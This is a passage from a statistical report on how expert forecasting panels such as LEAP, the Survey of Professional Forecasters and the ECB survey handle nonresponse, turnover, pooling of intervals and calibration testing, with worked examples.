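Raking assumes that within a group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. In LEAP, the few lab employees who answer have to represent all those who don't. If the lab employees who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer surveys, or their employers discourage it, then those who do answer expect slower progress than lab employees as a whole, and giving them more weight makes the panel's forecast worse.

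The same assumption is even harder to accept for LEAP's members of the public. The institute weights them by raking on age, gender, race, income, education and political party to match the US population. But a 60-year-old Republican who has spent weeks on earlier forecasting projects may think about AI quite differently from one who would never join such a project.

Raking also matches each characteristic separately, not their combinations. In the example, it matches the totals for lab employees and for people with ties to Effective Altruism, but the weighted number of lab employees with such ties can still be wrong. With only a few hundred respondents and eight characteristics, matching every combination would be impossible, because most combinations would contain nobody.

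#### Why LEAP's results barely moved

Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for each forecast, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts. The typical change for experts was zero in all three waves, and in the first wave the middle half of the changes ran from −0.07 to 0.01 standard deviations. Weighting moved some forecasts more, with the largest changes at −0.38 and 0.28. On the question about work hours, the published variance figures imply that experts' central answers have a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points, so a change of −0.38 would lower the median by about 6 points, from 18% to 12%. Murphy and colleagues don't report a change of that size for this question.

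This stability is good evidence that LEAP's headline medians don't depend on having too many respondents with ties to Effective Altruism. It is weaker evidence that those respondents have the same views as everyone else, because medians are hard to move. Suppose that 70% of the experts with ties to the movement, but only 42% of the others, gave forecasts above the panel's median. Even with that large difference of opinion, cutting the first group's share of the panel from 28% to 14% would only reduce the share of forecasts above the old median from 50% to 46%, and the new median would be just a few places lower in the ranking.

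Two corrections may also have cancelled out. If people with ties to Effective Altruism and people at top labs both expect faster progress than other experts, lowering one group's weight and raising the other's would leave the median about where it was. The institute could check this by raking on one characteristic at a time and publishing each result.

Comparing weighted and unweighted results can't show whether the experts who never joined agree with those who did, because both sets of results use the same few hundred people's answers. If everyone who joined is more interested in forecasting than the typical expert, and that interest affects their forecasts or the width of their intervals, both sets will be wrong in the same direction.

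### Worst-case limits

Without assuming anything about the missing answers, an analyst can calculate how far they could move the result. Suppose 80 members of a 100-person panel answer. The full panel's median would be roughly the 50th-lowest of the 100 forecasts.

If 20 of a panel's 100 members don't answer, the full panel's median lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the 80 forecasts received, whatever the missing forecasts would have been. The median here is the full panel's 50th-lowest forecast. If all 20 missing forecasts would have been lower than every forecast received, the median is the 30th-lowest of the 80, and 30/80 is 37.5%. If all 20 would have been higher, it is the 50th-lowest of the 80, and 50/80 is 62.5%.

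More generally, if a share *m* of the answers is missing, the full panel's quantile at probability *p* lies between these two quantiles of the respondents' answers:

- lower limit: (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)
- upper limit: *p* / (1 − *m*)

When the first formula gives a number below 0, or the second gives one above 1, there is no limit on that side. For the median, both limits disappear once half the answers are missing.

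| Share missing | Example | Full group's median lies between the respondents' |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Fall in LEAP's expert completions, second wave to third | 48th and 52nd percentiles |
| 10% | Superforecasters who didn't join LEAP | 44th and 56th |
| 20% | The panel of 100 above | 37.5th and 62.5th |
| 23% | Fall in LEAP's expert completions, first wave to second | 35th and 65th |
| 34% | The most that LEAP can have lost between its first wave and its eighth | 25th and 75th, roughly |
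| 93% | Experts on LEAP's list who didn't take part | No limits |

Missing answers from recruited experts are a manageable problem for LEAP's medians. The middle half of the experts' central estimates for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 ran from 9% to 30%. Even if a third of the panel had not answered that question, the full panel's median would still be between 9% and 30%, whatever the missing experts would have answered.

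For recruitment, the limits are too wide to be useful, because 3,733 of the 4,013 experts on the list didn't take part. The middle forecast is about the 2,007th-lowest, and it would belong to someone who never joined if the missing forecasts were all lower than the 280 received, or all higher. The median for everyone on the list could therefore be any figure from 0% to 100% of work hours. Similarly, if half of the participants hold some opinion, the share of the whole list that holds it could be anywhere from 3.5% to 96.5%.

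LEAP's results may still be right, but the claim that they represent the experts on the list depends on the assumption behind raking, and the panel's answers provide no evidence for that assumption. The institute could get some evidence by choosing 100 non-participants at random and paying them well to answer two or three questions. If 60 replied, the median for all non-participants would lie between about the 17th and 83rd percentiles of those 60 answers, apart from the usual sampling error. That range is wide, but it would rule out some possibilities, and a close match between the 60 answers and the panel's would be reassuring.

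The further a quantile is from the median, the fewer missing answers it takes to lose one of its limits, so missing answers are a bigger problem for anyone studying the panel's most extreme opinions than for someone who only needs the median. With 20% of answers missing, for example, the full panel's 10th percentile has no lower limit, because the missing forecasts could fill the whole bottom tenth.

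The same reasoning applies to coverage. Suppose 80% of a panel's intervals are available and 70% of those contain the outcome. Coverage for the full panel would be between 56% (0.8 × 70%), if none of the missing intervals would have contained the outcome, and 76% (56% + 20%), if all of them would have. If these are meant to be 80% intervals, missing answers can't fully explain the shortfall, because coverage would be below 80% even in the best case.

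### When turnover looks like a change of mind

When an analyst compares two waves, missing answers can also make a change in who responded look like a change in opinion. In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that 50 forecasters expected the US economy to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg and colleagues found that only 42 of the earlier survey's 48 participants had answered again, so six people answered only the earlier survey and eight only the later one. In principle, the fall could have come from replacing six optimists with eight pessimists, with the other 42 forecasts unchanged.

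The reasoning behind worst-case limits shows how much of the fall turnover could explain. This assumes that the published figures are medians and that the 42 regulars didn't change their forecasts. If the six who left had all forecast higher growth than every regular, the earlier median lay between the 24th- and 25th-lowest of the 42 regulars. If the eight newcomers all forecast lower growth than every regular, the later median lay between the 17th- and 18th-lowest. Turnover could therefore move the median at most seven places down the regulars' ranking. To explain the whole fall, those seven places in the middle of the ranking would have to span 1.5 percentage points of growth, a surprisingly wide disagreement about a quarter already under way. Most of the fall was probably a real change of opinion, but readers of the announcement couldn't have known that.

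Turnover can distort measured uncertainty just as easily. Engelberg and colleagues give an example with four forecasters of inflation:

| Forecaster | Median | Width of 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2 points |
| B | 4% | 1 point |
| C | 2% | 2 points |
| D | 2% | 1 point |
| Average of all four | 3% | 1.5 points |
| Average without D | 3.3% | 1.7 points |
| Average without A | 2.7% | 1.3 points |

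Even if no one changes a forecast, the panel will seem to expect higher inflation with less certainty if D misses the next survey, and lower inflation with more certainty if A misses it.

Engelberg and colleagues found that differences between forecasters lasted from one survey to the next. Forecasters who were relatively unsure in one survey tended to stay that way throughout their time on the panel, and those who expected high inflation tended to keep expecting it. The example would matter little if forecasters differed only by chance in each survey, since newcomers would then resemble the people they replaced.

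The panel also changed quickly. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 forecasters gave distributions in each survey. A year later, nine of them were absent and about ten others had taken their places. A comparison across a year therefore involved 43 or 44 people, of whom only about 25 had answered both times. About 43% of the changes in forecast are unknown, so the worst-case limits on the median change for the whole group run from about the 13th to the 87th percentile of the changes among those who answered both times. That range will often include both a rise and a fall.

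The euro-area survey has the same problem. *Macroeconomic forecast uncertainty in the euro area*, which uses ECB survey data from 1999 to 2014, reports in its abstract that changes in who responded could have a large effect on the panel's measured uncertainty.

#### Comparing the same people

Engelberg and colleagues, in their 2011 journal version, warn against using the panel's average to track opinion over time. They prefer to track individual forecasters, for instance by plotting each one's median against the width of her interval, with an arrow to her position in the next survey. For analysts who need a single line on a chart, they recommend calculating it from a group whose membership stays fixed.

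A fixed group gets smaller the longer the comparison lasts. In 2004 the Philadelphia Fed's staff considered setting up an experimental panel of people who had taken part in every survey since the start of 1999, but found that nobody had. Comparing one wave with the next avoids this shrinkage because each comparison needs only the people who answered both waves. However, the group then changes between comparisons.

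LEAP's comparison of its first and eighth waves used a fixed group of this kind, but people who stayed may have changed their minds differently from those who left. An expert who concluded that AI was overhyped might well lose interest in a monthly survey about it. Assuming the published percentages apply to the 264 who stayed, 15% of them raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If 399 people started, between 10% and 44% of them could have raised their forecast by that much, and between 7% and 41% could have lowered it by that much. The comparison shows how forecasts changed among those who stayed, but it can't establish that more of the original members went up than down.

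### Estimating what absent members would have said

The usual ways of handling a missed survey are crude. Averaging only the answers that arrive can make the result jump when a forecaster with unusual views is absent. The analyst can fill the gap with the absent member's last answer, but that may be long out of date. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping an estimated forecast for each absent member and updating it based on the other members' answers.

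Suppose a panel has two members whose forecasts count equally. Before the survey, the analyst expects each to forecast inflation of 2%, is equally uncertain about both forecasts, and believes they have a correlation of 0.9. The first member answers 3% and the second doesn't reply.

- Dropping the absent member gives a combined forecast of 3%.
- Reusing her last answer, if it was 2%, gives 2.5%.
- Estimating her forecast gives 2 + 0.9 × (3 − 2), or 2.9%, and a combined forecast of 2.95%.

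The estimate also has a margin of error. Knowing the first member's answer removes 81% of the variance in the second member's forecast, since 0.9² = 0.81. The method multiplies the remaining 19% by the square of her weight and adds it to the variance of the combined forecast. If the correlation were zero, her estimated forecast would stay at 2% and all of its variance would remain. A missing answer therefore makes the combined forecast less certain, and more so if no other member's forecasts are correlated with those of the absent member.

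The full method also uses past outcomes. It treats inflation as a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' forecasts, and revises the constant, the weights and the size of the remaining error every quarter. When a member is absent, her weight passes mostly to the members whose forecasts move with hers. When she returns, the method shifts the weight back to her gradually to avoid a jump.

#### How well it worked

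Johnson and colleagues tested the method on year-ahead forecasts of euro-area inflation from the ECB's survey. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, many of them with long gaps. Johnson and colleagues used the 16 who had given the most distributions and had answered often enough in the early years to provide a starting point. These 16 answered more regularly than the typical member, and the researchers found that regular participants tended to make smaller errors. They used the first 42 quarters, up to mid-2010, to set up the method and the next 57 to test it.

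The main benchmark was the equally weighted average of the distributions available each quarter, which more elaborate methods often fail to beat. Johnson and colleagues compared the root mean squared errors of the two forecasts and the probability density each gave to the actual outcome. They summed the logarithm of the ratio of the method's density to the average's over all quarters, so a positive total favours the method.

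| Treatment of absent members | Typical error, relative to the simple average | Total log density gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (simple average) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reuse their last forecast | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Use their own past average | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Estimate their forecast (Johnson and colleagues) | 0.92 to 0.93 | 32 to 33 |

The new method's errors were 7% to 8% smaller. Its log score was higher by a total of 33 over 57 quarters, or 0.58 per quarter, so its forecasts gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much density on average. The easiest repair, filling a member's gaps with her last forecast, did worse than ignoring her.

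The new method's average advantage was spread very unevenly over the test period. For much of that time the methods performed similarly, and the new one was sometimes worse. Most of its advantage came during the COVID-19 pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. Central banks most need good forecasts in quarters like these, but they amount to little more than one episode, and the next one may be different.

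It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the treatment of absent members. The simple average does not adjust for past errors, while the new method updates its constant, weights and uncertainty every quarter. During the inflation surge, it shifted weight sharply from the forecasters to the constant. A fairer test would compare it with a method that updates in the same way but handles absences crudely. Johnson and colleagues left out that test because the standard version of such a method needs a complete panel, and filling in so many missing forecasts would have confused the comparison.

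The researchers' robustness checks suggest that the improvement in point forecasts depends on using present members' answers to estimate those of absent members, but that nearly all of the density gain remains without this. The main results assume a correlation of 0.99 between every pair of members, which the researchers chose rather than estimated from the data. With a correlation of zero, present members' answers contribute nothing to the estimates for absent members. Typical errors were then 13% to 16% larger than the simple average's, but the density gain was still about 30.

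The best correlation setting also depends on the variable. In a second test, on unemployment, a correlation of zero gave the smallest errors, cutting the typical error from about 1.8 percentage points to between 1.1 and 1.2. The setting of 0.99 that worked for inflation gave errors of 1.7 to 1.9 points. An analyst has to choose the correlation before knowing the outcomes, so she may not get the gains of the setting that turns out best.

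LEAP couldn't yet use the full method, because too few of its questions have resolved to fit the weights. It could use the simpler part, which estimates an absent panelist's forecast from her earlier answers and the answers of panelists who usually agree with her. That would smooth the results from wave to wave. It wouldn't correct for the experts who never joined, because they have given no forecasts to base estimates on.

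## Combining many panelists' intervals into one

A panel with several hundred members produces several hundred intervals for each question, but most readers want just one. Analysts summarise the intervals in at least three ways, and the results can look similar enough that readers confuse them.

### Three ranges for one question

Murphy and colleagues publish all three ranges for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. They do the same for the share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

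| Range | Work hours, 2030 | Drug sales, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% | 10% to 43% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | 8.4% to 53.8% |

The third range reflects both the disagreement between experts shown in the first and the individual uncertainty shown in the second. It comes from a pooled distribution, which is the weighted average of the experts' individual distributions. If you repeatedly chose an expert at random and drew an outcome from her distribution, half of the outcomes would fall between 7.3% and 34.6%.

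If every expert gave a median of 18%, the first range would shrink to a single point, but the other two would still show the experts' uncertainty. If each expert were instead certain of a different figure, the second range would shrink to a point even though the panel still disagreed, and the third would match the first.

The range from 9% to 28% can also serve as a combined forecast. Half of the experts put the chance of an outcome below 9% at 25% or more, and half put it at 25% or less, so the panel's median probability for such an outcome is 25%. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes combining forecasts by taking the median probability at each value. If the experts are independent and well calibrated, the result is better calibrated than an average of their distributions. Neither condition is likely to hold for a panel whose members read the same news and tend to give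 narrow intervals.

### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

The two main methods can give very different answers. Suppose two panelists forecast the percentage of new cars that will be electric in 2030. Panelist A's quartiles are 10% and 20%, and panelist B's are 40% and 60%.

To average the quantiles, the analyst takes the midpoint of the two lower quartiles and the midpoint of the two upper quartiles. This gives a combined 50% interval of 25% to 40%.

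To average the distributions, she first needs a complete distribution for each panelist. If both are bell curves, A's has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and B's has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 14.8 points. The analyst then averages the two panelists' probabilities at each value:

- A sees a 50% chance of an outcome below 15%, and B sees about a 1% chance. The average is about 25%, so the pooled 25th percentile is about 15%.
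- A is almost certain of an outcome below 50%, and B sees a 50% chance. The average is about 75%, so the pooled 75th percentile is about 50%.

The pooled 50% interval therefore runs from about 15% to 50%, more than twice as wide as the first one.

Both combined forecasts have a mean of 32.5%. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the means always match and that the quantile average has the lower variance. The shapes also differ. Averaging the quantiles of two bell curves gives another bell curve, while averaging their probabilities can give a curve with two peaks (*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, 2021).

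In this example, the quantile average peaks where neither panelist expects the outcome. A sees a 9% chance of a figure between 25% and 40%, and B sees a 20% chance, yet the combined forecast gives that range 50%. If B's quartiles were 70% and 90% instead, the quantile average's 50% interval would shift to between 40% and 55%, still 15 points wide, while the pooled interval would widen to about 15% to 80%. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are.

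### How much of the spread is disagreement

An analyst can split the variance of a pooled distribution into two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the panelists' variances + variance of the panelists' means

In the electric car forecasts, the panelists' variances are about 55 and 220, with an average of 137. Their means are each 17.5 points from the pooled mean, so the variance of the means is 17.5², or 306. The total variance is about 444, of which 31% (137/444) comes from uncertainty within panelists and 69% from disagreement between them.

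The variance in LEAP's pooled forecasts is split more evenly between the two. Across all the questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. For AI's share of work hours, the pool's standard deviation rises from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the within-expert share of the variance falls from 65% to 53%. Expressed as standard deviations, individual uncertainty grows from about 5 points to 16, and disagreement grows faster, from about 3 points to 15. On the drug question, the within-expert share instead rises, from 41% for 2030 to 48% for 2040.

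### Fitting a curve to three numbers

LEAP's panelists give three quantiles rather than a complete distribution, so the institute fits a distribution to each panelist's answers. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as investment. Both distributions have two adjustable parameters, so they usually can't match three quantiles exactly. The institute chooses the curve whose quantiles have the smallest total squared distance from the panelist's own, then averages the panelists' curves using the panel's survey weights.

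The person in the earlier example gave quartiles of $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion for AI investment in 2030. The best-fitting gamma curve has quartiles of about $170 billion, $267 billion and $397 billion, which is close enough for most purposes. It puts her 95th percentile at about $650 billion, compared with $740 billion and $1.2 trillion for the two curves already discussed, and we can't tell from her answers which is right. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

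The tails affect the variance more than they affect the quartiles. For this person, a lognormal curve has a variance more than a third larger than the gamma curve's. The fattest-tailed of the three curves has an infinite variance, which would make it impossible to divide the total between uncertainty and disagreement. The even split in LEAP's results therefore depends partly on the choice of curves, although the problem is smaller for percentages, which cannot exceed 100%.

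Even a pooled 50% interval depends on tails that panelists didn't describe. In the electric car example, the panelists' medians and quartiles don't show how much of B's lowest quarter lies below 15%, so the pooled 25th percentile could be anywhere from 10% to 15%. Similarly, the pooled 75th percentile could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, which means the interval could be 35 to 50 points wide. This is another reason to ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles as well.

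### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Murphy and colleagues use the pooled distribution to describe their experts' views and caution that it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. They cite Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that averaging calibrated distributions gives a miscalibrated one.

A calibrated panelist's interval already allows for everything she doesn't know, including what the other panelists know. Pooling widens it further to allow for their disagreement, even though the combined central forecast is usually more accurate than a single panelist's, because some of the errors cancel out.

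This numerical example is adapted from Knüppel and Krüger's *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*. Suppose three independent things, each with a variance of 1, determine how far inflation will be from its usual rate: energy prices, wages, and events that nobody can foresee. One panelist knows the effect of energy prices and the other knows the effect of wages, so each correctly reports a variance of 2.

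The average of their forecasts includes half the energy effect and half the wage effect, so its expected squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1, or 1.5. The expected disagreement between the two forecasts, measured as the variance of their means, is 0.5. The pool's variance is the panelists' variance of 2 plus this disagreement, or 2.5 on average, which is too large by 1.

In general, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement if the panelists' own variances are right on average. The proof uses an identity that holds whatever the outcome:

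average of the panelists' squared errors = squared error of their average forecast + disagreement

If the panelists' variances match their squared errors, the average forecast's expected squared error is their average variance *minus* the disagreement. The pool's variance is instead the average variance *plus* the disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends several such results from squared error to a wide family of other scores.

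#### When panelists are overprecise

The extra width helps if the panelists' own intervals are too narrow. The table shows how often 80% intervals would contain the outcome in the inflation example, first with calibrated panelists and then with panelists whose intervals are two thirds as wide as they should be. All the forecasts follow bell curves.

| 80% interval from | Calibrated panelists | Overprecise panelists |
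|---|---|---|
| One panelist | 80% | 61% |
| Averaging quantiles | 86% | 68% |
| Averaging distributions | 89% | 76% |

With calibrated panelists, both methods give intervals that are too wide, but the quantile average is closer to 80%. With overprecise panelists, averaging the distributions comes much closer to 80%. This works because the panelists' disagreement happens to be about as large as the uncertainty they left out. If they all made the same mistaken assumption, they would agree, and the averaged distribution would be as overprecise as they were.

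The identity also implies that the experts' average squared error can't be smaller than their disagreement, because a squared error can't be negative. In LEAP's question about drug sales in 2030, disagreement makes up 59% of the pool's variance and the experts' own uncertainty makes up the other 41%. So their average squared error on this question will be at least 1.4 times what they expected, whatever sales turn out to be.

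For work hours, disagreement between experts makes up 47% of the pool's variance and their stated uncertainty makes up 53%. The experts' average squared error is their disagreement plus the squared error of the average forecast, so it can match their stated uncertainty only if the average forecast's squared error is 6% of the pool's variance. With a standard deviation of 22 points, the average forecast would have to be only about 5 points from the truth, which would be remarkably accurate for a five-year forecast of how a new technology will spread. One question is weak evidence, and the calculation relies on the institute's fitted curves. But an even split across LEAP's questions is unlikely if the experts are well calibrated. Until enough questions have resolved to measure their calibration, this is a good reason to prefer the pooled interval to the narrower quantile average.

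### Tests on real panels

Cooke compared the two methods on 49 expert panels conducted since 2006. The panels' 530 experts had answered a total of 580 test questions from their own fields, for which the researchers knew the answers. For each panel, Cooke calculated the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly as the combined forecast. When this probability was below 5%, he rejected the forecast as miscalibrated.

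He rejected the quantile average on 28 of the 49 panels, and on 15 of those the probability was below 0.1%. He rejected the average of the distributions on only two panels. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the test individually, so most of the forecasts that went into the quantile averages were miscalibrated. The quantile averages were also much narrower than the averaged distributions, and scored about twice as high on Cooke's measure of informativeness.

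Results varied widely between panels. On one panel of six experts with 20 test questions, the probability was about two in ten billion for the quantile average and 88% for the average of the distributions. On another panel, with 12 experts and 13 questions, the quantile average did better, with 93% against 33% for the average of the distributions.

This is strong evidence against averaging quantiles on panels like these, but weaker evidence that the pooled distributions were calibrated. The panels averaged about 12 test questions each, too few to reliably detect intervals that are moderately too wide. Cooke developed a rival method that weights experts by their past performance, but this gives him no obvious stake in which of the two unweighted averages does better.

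By contrast, when Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better, both when the pooled distribution was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Knüppel and Krüger note that the Philadelphia Fed and the ECB nevertheless average their panelists' distributions rather than their quantiles.

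The two sets of results may conflict because the panels differ. Professional forecasters of next year's growth use much the same data and often have similar central estimates, so ignoring the distance between them does little harm. Cooke's experts estimated less familiar quantities, and their intervals could be far apart. The source of the disagreement also matters. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites Busetti (2017), in which averaging quantiles performed better when the individual forecasts had large biases. If one forecaster is usually too high and another too low, averaging cancels their errors, and the distance between them is a poor measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

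Knüppel and Krüger tested a different remedy, which moves every distribution to the same mean before averaging them. This keeps the forecasters' average variance but removes their disagreement. They applied it to two statistical forecasts of US inflation, one of them built around professional forecasters' central estimates, over 170 quarters from 1976 to 2018. With equal weights, the change made no statistically significant difference one quarter ahead. Five quarters ahead, the improvement was statistically significant but small, giving the actual outcome only about 1% more probability density on average. Both forecasts' variances were too large before pooling, which favoured a method that narrows the result.

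Analysts can also compromise between averaging distributions and averaging quantiles. On a graph of cumulative probability, the first means averaging vertically and the second means averaging horizontally. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a line at an angle between the two. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, let the angle change across the distribution. In their study of Covid-19 death forecasts, one kind of averaging could be better for the extreme quantiles and the other for the central ones. Choosing the angles from past performance requires a record of outcomes that LEAP doesn't yet have.

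### Getting a single number from intervals

Some users want a single best estimate from the panel, and intervals are a poor basis for one. Suppose an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A panelist who gives it a 15% chance and one who gives it an 85% chance would both report an 80% interval from 0 to 1, so the analyst couldn't tell their forecasts apart.

Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, work out how much accuracy an analyst can guarantee when the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. They assume that experts report truthfully and that each additional expert's information adds no more than the last. Combining intervals from *n* experts is guaranteed to improve on always guessing the midpoint of the possible range only if the intervals' stated probability is below 1/√*n*. That limit is 71% for two experts, 50% for four and 10%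 for 100, so 80% intervals can't provide this guarantee for any panel of two or more.

Using the experts' medians guarantees some improvement for any number of experts, although the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the panel grows. An ordinary panel should do much better than the worst case, but the result supports asking experts for a central estimate as well as bounds, instead of using the midpoint of the bounds.

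## Testing calibration, and the record of economic panels

The right width for a combined interval depends on how well calibrated the panelists are, which an analyst can learn only by comparing their intervals with outcomes. The simplest test is to count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals.

### Counting hits

Suppose a panelist has given 80% intervals on 20 unrelated questions, and 11 of the intervals contained the outcome. If she were calibrated, she would average 16 hits, and the chance of exactly *k* hits would be C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 20. The chance of 11 or fewer hits would be about 1%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for her record. Thirteen hits would be much weaker evidence against her calibration, because a calibrated panelist gets 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. A calibrated panelist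 has only a 1.2% chance of getting all 20, so that result would suggest that her intervals are too wide.

An analyst who tests 300 calibrated panelists separately should expect about three of them to score 11 or fewer by luck. The analyst would be wrong to single out those three afterwards as overconfident.

### Misses below and above

Two panelists can have the same hit rate for different reasons. The table gives the long-run results for 80% intervals when forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves.

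| Fault | Outcome below | Outcome inside | Outcome above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Intervals two thirds as wide as they should be | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| Right width, but centred one standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |

Misses fall on both sides of the intervals when a panelist is overprecise, but mostly on one side when she is biased. Someone who noticed only the biased panelist's 60% hit rate would have to widen her intervals by 44% to raise it to 80%, whereas moving them upwards would fix the problem without widening them.

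With nine misses, as in the example of 11 hits out of 20, a split of five and four is no evidence of bias. Even a split at least as uneven as seven and two happens 18% of the time when both sides are equally likely. A split of eight and one, or nine and none, happens only 4% of the time.

### Where each outcome fell

A density forecast allows a finer test than an interval, which only divides outcomes into three groups. The probability integral transform, which Ganics and colleagues used to choose their weights, is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the outcome. It is *u* = F(*x*), where F is her cumulative distribution and *x* is the outcome.

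A panelist might put 10% on growth below zero, 15% on 0% to 1%, 30% on 1% to 2%, 30% on 2% to 3% and 15% on anything higher. If growth turns out to be 2.4%, and we assume she spread her probability evenly within the 2% to 3% bin, then *u* is 10% + 15% + 30% + 0.4 × 30%, or 67%. The outcome fell at the 67th percentile of her distribution.

Over many forecasts, the share of outcomes in each fifth of the distribution reveals the faults in the earlier table, as well as intervals that are too wide:

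| Forecasts | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two thirds of the right width | 29% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 29% |
| One and a half times the right width | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centred one standard deviation too low | 3% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 56% |

LEAP's three percentiles allow a coarser version of this test, because they divide the possible values into four groups that should each receive a quarter of the outcomes. Suppose 40 unrelated questions resolve, with 16 outcomes below the panelist's 25th percentile, 6 between the 25th and the median, 5 between the median and the 75th, and 13 above the 75th. Each group was expected to have 10, and squaring the four differences, dividing each by 10 and adding them up gives 8.6. Calibrated forecasts would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time,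 so this result is evidence that the panelist's outcomes fall in the outer groups too often.

Like a good hit rate, an even spread doesn't show whether the forecasts were more useful than the historical record. An open-ended bin also makes the calculation imprecise. If a forecaster in early 2009 put a 60% probability on outcomes below −1%, any outcome in that bin could have a transform anywhere between 0% and 60%.

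### Pinball loss

To compare two panelists, an analyst needs a score that takes account of width as well as misses. Pinball loss does this for one quantile at a time. If a panelist gives *q* as her quantile at probability *p*, and the outcome is *x*, her loss is:

- *p* × (*x* − *q*) if the outcome is at or above *q*
- (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *x*) if it is below *q*

If an expert gives 9 as her 25th percentile, an outcome of 12 gives her a penalty of 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, and an outcome of 5 gives her a penalty of 0.75 × 4, or 3. The penalty per point is three times as large when the outcome falls below her answer, because she said this would happen only a quarter of the time.

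Those penalties give her a reason to report her 25th percentile honestly. If she raises her answer slightly, her penalty grows by 0.75 per point when the outcome is below it and shrinks by 0.25 per point when the outcome is above it. These effects balance when she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below her answer, which is the definition of her 25th percentile.

The losses at the two ends of an interval add up to something simple. A 50% interval costs a quarter of its width, plus the distance by which the outcome missed it. An 80% interval costs a tenth of its width, plus the same distance. Take the three imaginary forecasters of economic growth from the start of the report, whose 80% intervals were 8 points, 3 points and 1 point wide, with 20, 20 and 60 misses in 100. If every miss was by one point, their average losses were:

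- A: 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0
- B: 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- C: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7

B rightly scores best, but C, who is badly overprecise, beats A, who is calibrated. Pinball loss rewards useful forecasts, and a narrow interval that misses by a little can be more useful than a very wide one that nearly always hits. To check calibration, an analyst still has to count hits and misses.

The loss is also measured in the units of the question, so if an analyst added losses across questions, a miss of $100 billion on AI investment would far outweigh a miss of 10 percentage points on AI's share of work hours. Dividing each loss by that of a simple benchmark, such as a forecast based on past changes, makes the losses more comparable.

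### Fewer tests than forecasts

All of these tests overstate the certainty of their results if the analyst treats related outcomes as separate evidence. A recession, for example, can send growth, employment, investment and share prices outside their intervals in the same year. Suppose a panel answers *n* questions, and the correlation between a hit on one and a hit on any other is *r*. The answers then give about as much information about the hit rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions would. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is only three. Asking 200 such questions would barely help, because the number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

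Overlapping horizons have a similar effect. If the news in each quarter is independent, the correlation between the errors of one-year forecasts is 0.75 for surveys one quarter apart, 0.5 for two quarters and 0.25 for three. The variance of the average error is then four times what it would be without overlap (1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4), so ten years of quarterly surveys give about ten independent tests instead of 40. Hits are less correlated than errors, so overlap affects a count of hits somewhat less.

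Nor do extra panelists solve the problem. Johnson and colleagues found strong correlations between the errors of different forecasters in the ECB's survey.

### The financial officers

The best-known test of a business panel used Duke University's survey of finance chiefs, from before it became a panel of regular participants. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined their forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Each executive gave the return they expected over the next year, along with a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they completed the sentence "There is a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than". The question for the upper bound was worded the same way, so the two bounds should have formed an 80% interval. A separate question covered the average annual return over the next ten years.

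The sample covers 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, with 13,346 one-year forecasts. Duke contacted between 2,000 and 3,000 executives each quarter, and 5% to 8% usually replied. Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to respond, though they could check this only using company characteristics.

Only 36.3% of the one-year intervals contained the actual return. (The paper's text also gives the figure as 36.6%.) The misses fell almost equally on the two sides:

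| Quarters | Return below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
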